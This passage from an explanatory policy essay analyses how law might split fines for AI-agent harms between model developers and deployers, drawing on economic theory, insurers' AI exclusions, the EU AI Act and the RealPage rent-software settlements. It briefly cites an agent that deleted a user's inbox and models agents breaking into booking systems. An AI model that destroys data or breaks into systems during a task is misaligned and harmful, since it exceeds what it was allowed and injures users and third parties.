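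The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this result in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). If several parties can each vary their effort by small amounts, and their shares must add up to exactly the joint gain or loss, no division gives all of them enough reason to make the right effort. One solution is for an outsider to let the shares add up to more or less than the joint amount, as a state does when it fines both companies in full.

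Joint and several liability lets the state or a victim collect the whole sum from any of the companies responsible. This helps ensure that somebody pays, but it may not give both companies enough reason to take care. If the regulator always collects from the developer because the developer is richer, the result is the same as fining the developer alone, unless the developer can then recover half from the deployer, which makes it an even split. The total is $270 million in both cases. The AI LEAD Act's rule that releases deployers from a case when the developer can pay would have a similar effect.

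Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so Tesla owed only its 33% share of the compensation in *Benavides*. This protects a rich company from paying for a poor one's fault, but it can leave victims uncompensated for a large part of their loss.

A deployer with $60,000 can't lose more than that, so it won't spend $100,000 on the approval step under any rule. If half the deployers are judgment-proof in this way, fining deployers alone raises the total to $400 million, while fining both in full keeps it at $245 million because the richer deployers still take the step. If every deployer were this poor, fining deployers alone would achieve nothing, and each of the other rules would give a total of $270 million. Including the developer therefore matters more when many deployers are small.

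### Charging for the same harm twice

If the law fines both companies in full, it collects an average of $200 million a year for $100 million of harm, which raises the obvious objection that it charges for the same harm twice. Criminal law does something similar without much controversy. A court doesn't halve a burglar's sentence because he had an accomplice, and in the *New York Central* case, the court fined both the railroad and its employee.

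Fining both the deployer and the developer the full amount of the harm doesn't make either company overspend on precautions, as long as they can't make deals with each other. Each break-in a company prevents saves it $50,000 in fines, which equals the harm the break-in would have caused.

The objection is stronger when applied to how many agents run. With both precautions in place, a deployer's agent does $100,000 of harm a year and its approval step costs another $100,000. Leaving aside the cost of retraining, which doesn't depend on the number of deployers, the service is worth running if its value exceeds $200,000 a year. But if both parties are fined in full, the deployer also bears the developer's $100,000 in fines through a higher price. A service worth $250,000 a year would then close even though it is worth running.

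Fining only companies that omit a precaution creates the opposite problem by leaving too many services open. As under any negligence rule, companies that take the precaution pay nothing for the 2,000 break-ins that still happen.

A legislature could combine the two rules by fining the deployer for every break-in and the developer only if it had failed to retrain. Both would then take their precautions, and the fines would average $100 million a year, the same as the harm. The legislature could instead fine the developer for every break-in and the deployer only for omitting the approval step. The company that pays for every break-in has more reason to look for new precautions, so this should be the company whose precautions the regulator understands least.

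### When contracts undo the law's choice

Sykes's point about employers and employees goes back to Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). If both parties can pay and can bargain at no cost, it doesn't matter whom the law makes liable, except that it affects which of them ends up richer.

Suppose the law fines only deployers. A deployer with the approval step still has four break-ins a year, and a retrained model would save it $100,000 in fines. The developer could spend $20 million on retraining and raise its price by $50,000 per deployer, which would earn it an extra $50 million and still leave each deployer $50,000 better off. If the law fines only the developer, the developer could give each deployer a $120,000 discount for adding the approval step, because each deployer that adds it would save the developer $150,000 in fines. In both cases the total falls to $220 million.

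However, the companies can't reduce the total fine by contract. With full fines on both, the deployer and developer together pay $100,000 for each break-in. Suppose a second reviewer would cost $90,000 and prevent one more break-in at each deployer. The two companies would gain by sharing that expense, although it prevents only $50,000 of harm. So if contracts work well, the law should charge for the harm only once. Full fines on both make more sense when contracts work badly, which there are several reasons to expect with AI agents.

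Suppliers' standard terms often cap what they owe a customer. For example, the law might fine only deployers, and the developer might promise to reimburse those with an approval step, up to $30,000 a year each. The authorities have a 68% chance of catching at least one of a deployer's four break-ins, so the developer expects to pay about $20,500 per deployer. Retraining would reduce this to about $13,100. Across 1,000 deployers, that would save the developer about $7 million, but retraining costs $20 million, so the developer wouldn't do it. With a cap of $300,000, retraining would save about $69 million, so the developer would do it.

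Indemnities, promises to cover another company's losses, can do more damage. If the law fines only the developer but the developer's terms make deployers reimburse every fine, the developer has no reason to retrain the agent. Solvent deployers add the approval step, and the total rises from $270 million to $300 million. A well-informed deployer would demand a lower price in return for accepting such a term, but small companies rarely negotiate with a large developer. A ban on such terms should still leave developers free to pay for deployers' precautions.

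Deployers also can't easily tell how safe a model is. With the approval step, a deployer averages four break-ins a year on the original model and two on the retrained one. But if break-ins happen independently, about a quarter of the deployers on the original model will have two or fewer in a given year by luck. A deployer that can't see the difference won't pay extra for the safer model. Regulators could help by publishing incident rates for each model, since the difference would be obvious across 1,000 deployers.

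Free riding can prevent a deal even when everyone knows retraining works. If every deployer gets the retrained model, each would prefer the others to pay for it. A developer can solve this by raising its price for all of them or by selling the safer model separately. The developer of a free open-weight model can't do either, so deployers would have to organise a joint payment.

### Insurers

Insurers might notice a difference in break-ins between the two models that individual deployers can't. If an insurer covered 100 deployers on each model, all with approval steps, and they reported every break-in, it would expect about 400 a year on the original model and 200 on the retrained one. It could then charge more to insure deployers using the original model.

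Compulsory insurance could also influence deployers that have only $60,000, if the law let insurers cover the fines. With the retrained model, an insurer would expect to pay $250,000 a year for a deployer without the approval step and $100,000 for one with it. If premiums reflected this difference, a deployer that added the step would save more on its premium than the step cost. Some small deployers would close because they couldn't afford the premium, which would be the right result if their services were worth less than the harm and the precautions.

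But insurers have started to limit their exposure to AI. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced exclusions for generative AI. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, Verisk defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code. An agent that runs on a language model would almost certainly fit this definition.

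Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) explains that one of the forms removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, told the magazine that more and more insurers are filing with state regulators to use these exclusions.

The exclusion for general liability policies is optional, and Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber, professional and other policies may still cover some losses from AI. If an agent broke into a company's booking system, the company would probably claim for lost business and repairs, which a general liability policy may not have covered even without the exclusion. The exclusions matter more for agents that can injure people or damage property.

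An insurance exclusion gives a rich deployer more reason to be careful, because the deployer has to pay damages itself. A poor deployer just becomes less able to pay its victims. If insurers withdraw from small deployers, a legislature has more reason to make the developer pay part of the cost.

Better records might bring some insurers back. Li, an actuary, writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that insurers struggle to price the risk because agents leave a thin audit trail and don't behave the same way each time. Li mentions an OpenClaw agent that deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. It was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why. A duty to keep logs would give insurers a better audit trail, and data from many deployers would help them account for the inconsistent behaviour.

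### How a weak rule for one company can backfire

Rules for deployers can also affect what developers do voluntarily. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses this with a mathematical model. A developer builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. They share the revenue, which rises as the finished product gets safer. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both. A company that doesn't want to meet its minimum has to leave the market.

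In the simplest version, the developer raises safety to a level *b*₀, at a cost of *b*₀². The specialist then raises it to *b*₁, at a cost of (*b*₁ − *b*₀)². The revenue is *b*₁. If the two split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, the developer stops at 0.25 and the specialist at 0.5. Each earns 0.1875 after costs.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4, a lower level of safety than it already has. The developer can now spend nothing on safety and rely on the specialist to reach 0.4 alone. The developer's profit rises to 0.2, the specialist's falls to 0.04, and the product is a fifth less safe than without the rule.

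With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. A lower minimum changes nothing, since the developer would lose too much revenue by doing no safety work. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model there is always some weak minimum for the specialist that backfires, provided both companies get part of the revenue. The effect is larger when the developer gets a bigger share, which is a reason to worry about markets with a few powerful developers.

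Setting a minimum for both companies can work much better. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, the product becomes twice as safe as without regulation, and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The regulation lets the developer rely on the specialist's promise, because without it the specialist would gain by doing less than it had promised once the developer had done its part.

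Laufer and colleagues have no field data, and their results depend on the assumption that companies invest in safety because customers will pay for it. A break-in harms a stranger, so a developer may have been doing little to prevent it and would have little to cut back. A penalty is more likely to backfire for faults that annoy customers, such as agents losing their data.

The model also covers minimum standards but leaves out fines for each incident, which would give companies a reason to exceed the minimum. The result is therefore mainly a warning against requiring modest precautions from deployers while requiring nothing from developers.

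### Fines by role in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns different duties to different companies and fines each company for breaching its own. This resembles the rule of fining only the companies that failed to take their precaution. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act as amended by a July 2026 law.

Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. If a company builds a booking agent on Claude and sells it, that company is the agent's provider and Anthropic is the model's. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, but the Act exempts people who use one for personal purposes, so Andrew would have had no duties as a deployer.

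| Company | Main duties | Maximum fine for a large company |
|---|---|---|
| Any company | Not engaging in prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Managing risks, testing and documenting the system | €15 million or 3% |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Following the instructions, assigning human oversight, keeping logs | €15 million or 3% |
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Documenting the model and, for the most capable models, assessing and reducing serious risks | €15 million or 3%, if the breach was intentional or negligent |

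In each case, the higher of the two limits applies. When authorities set a fine on a provider or deployer, they consider how responsible it was, given the precautions it took, whether it reported the violation, and whether another authority has already fined it over the same activity. The Act doesn't require them to reduce a deployer's fine because the provider has paid one. Each company can therefore have to pay in full for breaching its own duties, even if both breaches contributed to the same harm.

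One of the 2026 amendments adds fines of up to €15 million or 3% for breaching certain duties to share information along the supply chain of a high-risk system. For example, if another company takes over such a system and becomes its provider, the original provider must give the new one the information and technical access it needs. This partly solves the problem that buyers can't tell how safe a supplier's AI is.

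Another amendment reduces the maximum fine for companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business but are still fairly small. For most violations, these companies now face the lower of the two limits. One with a turnover of €100 million could previously have paid up to €15 million for breaching its duties as a deployer, but can now pay at most €3 million.

The law also postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Some of the rules that already apply divide responsibility by role. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, notes that providers and deployers have had separate transparency duties since 2 August 2026. A provider has to mark synthetic images so that software can detect them, while a deployer has to tell people when it shows them a deepfake.

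The new ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on AI-generated sexual images of real people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026, divides responsibility between providers and deployers more sharply. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to produce such material, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against it. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of producing the material. It doesn't break the ban by producing such material accidentally, or by using a system without proper safeguards for lawful purposes.

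This division makes sense for deliberate misuse, where the provider can make the system refuse and the deployer can choose not to ask. It would work poorly for break-ins by AI agents. The deployer of a booking agent seldom wants it to break in, so a rule based on the deployer's purpose would give the deployer no reason to restrict what the agent can do.

The AI Act as a whole also does little about such break-ins. A booking agent is probably not a high-risk system, so neither its provider nor its deployer would have the duties in the table's middle rows. Because the Act mostly excludes research and testing before release, it would probably not have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

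### Landlords and their software supplier

American authorities and renters sued both RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, and landlords who used it. They alleged that the software used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents, which helped competing landlords raise prices together. RealPage has denied wrongdoing. Its software isn't an AI agent, since landlords decide whether to accept its recommendations, but the case raises the same question of how to divide responsibility between a system's developer and the many companies that use it.

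Renters started suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords and property managers in late 2022 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). On 15 October 2026 the court approved 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth almost $360 million in total, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action* by Robins Kaplan, the firm representing the renters. The firm says the litigation is continuing. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, does not list RealPage among the settling defendants.

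Multifamily Dive reports that the largest payments came from Equity Residential ($56 million), Camden and Mid-America Apartment Communities ($53 million each), and Greystar ($50 million). Landlords in the later group of settlements also agreed to stop giving RealPage their confidential data and to stop using versions of its software that rely on competitors' data.

The US Justice Department and several states also sued RealPage and seven landlords (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, *Final Judgment*, 2026). In a November 2025 settlement with the department, RealPage accepted limits on the data it could collect and use but paid no financial penalty. The states did not join the settlement, according to Rico (2025).

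The landlord Greystar agreed to pay nine states $7 million and to stop using any company's software that relies on competitively sensitive information (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7 Million Settlement with Greystar*, 2025). LivCor, a landlord owned by the investment firm Blackstone, also agreed to pay nine states $7 million in penalties (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*).

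In these settlements, the landlords paid all of the money, while both they and RealPage had to change their conduct. This division makes some sense. If the allegations are true, the landlords benefited from higher rents, so making them pay reduces their reason to use such software. Restricting RealPage's use of data protects renters in every building that uses the software, much as retraining a model protects everyone its agents deal with.

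But an order to change a product costs a supplier much less than a penalty for having sold it. If software companies expect only such orders, they have little reason to check whether their next product breaks the law. RealPage could still have to pay the renters, so it is too early to say that suppliers can expect to face only such orders.

Antitrust law could make RealPage pay for far more than its own share. Each member of a price-fixing conspiracy is liable for triple the conspiracy's total overcharges, minus what others have paid to settle. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that a member that pays more than its share can't recover the excess from the others. If the renters proved $500 million of overcharges, they could collect about $1.14 billion from any remaining defendant that lost.

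This gives companies a strong reason to settle early, and it protects victims when some defendants can't pay. But how much a company pays then depends heavily on when it settles, rather than on what it could have prevented. For AI agents, it would be better to set each company's penalty in advance, so that the developer knows how much it will save by retraining the agent and the deployer knows how much it will save by adding an approval step.
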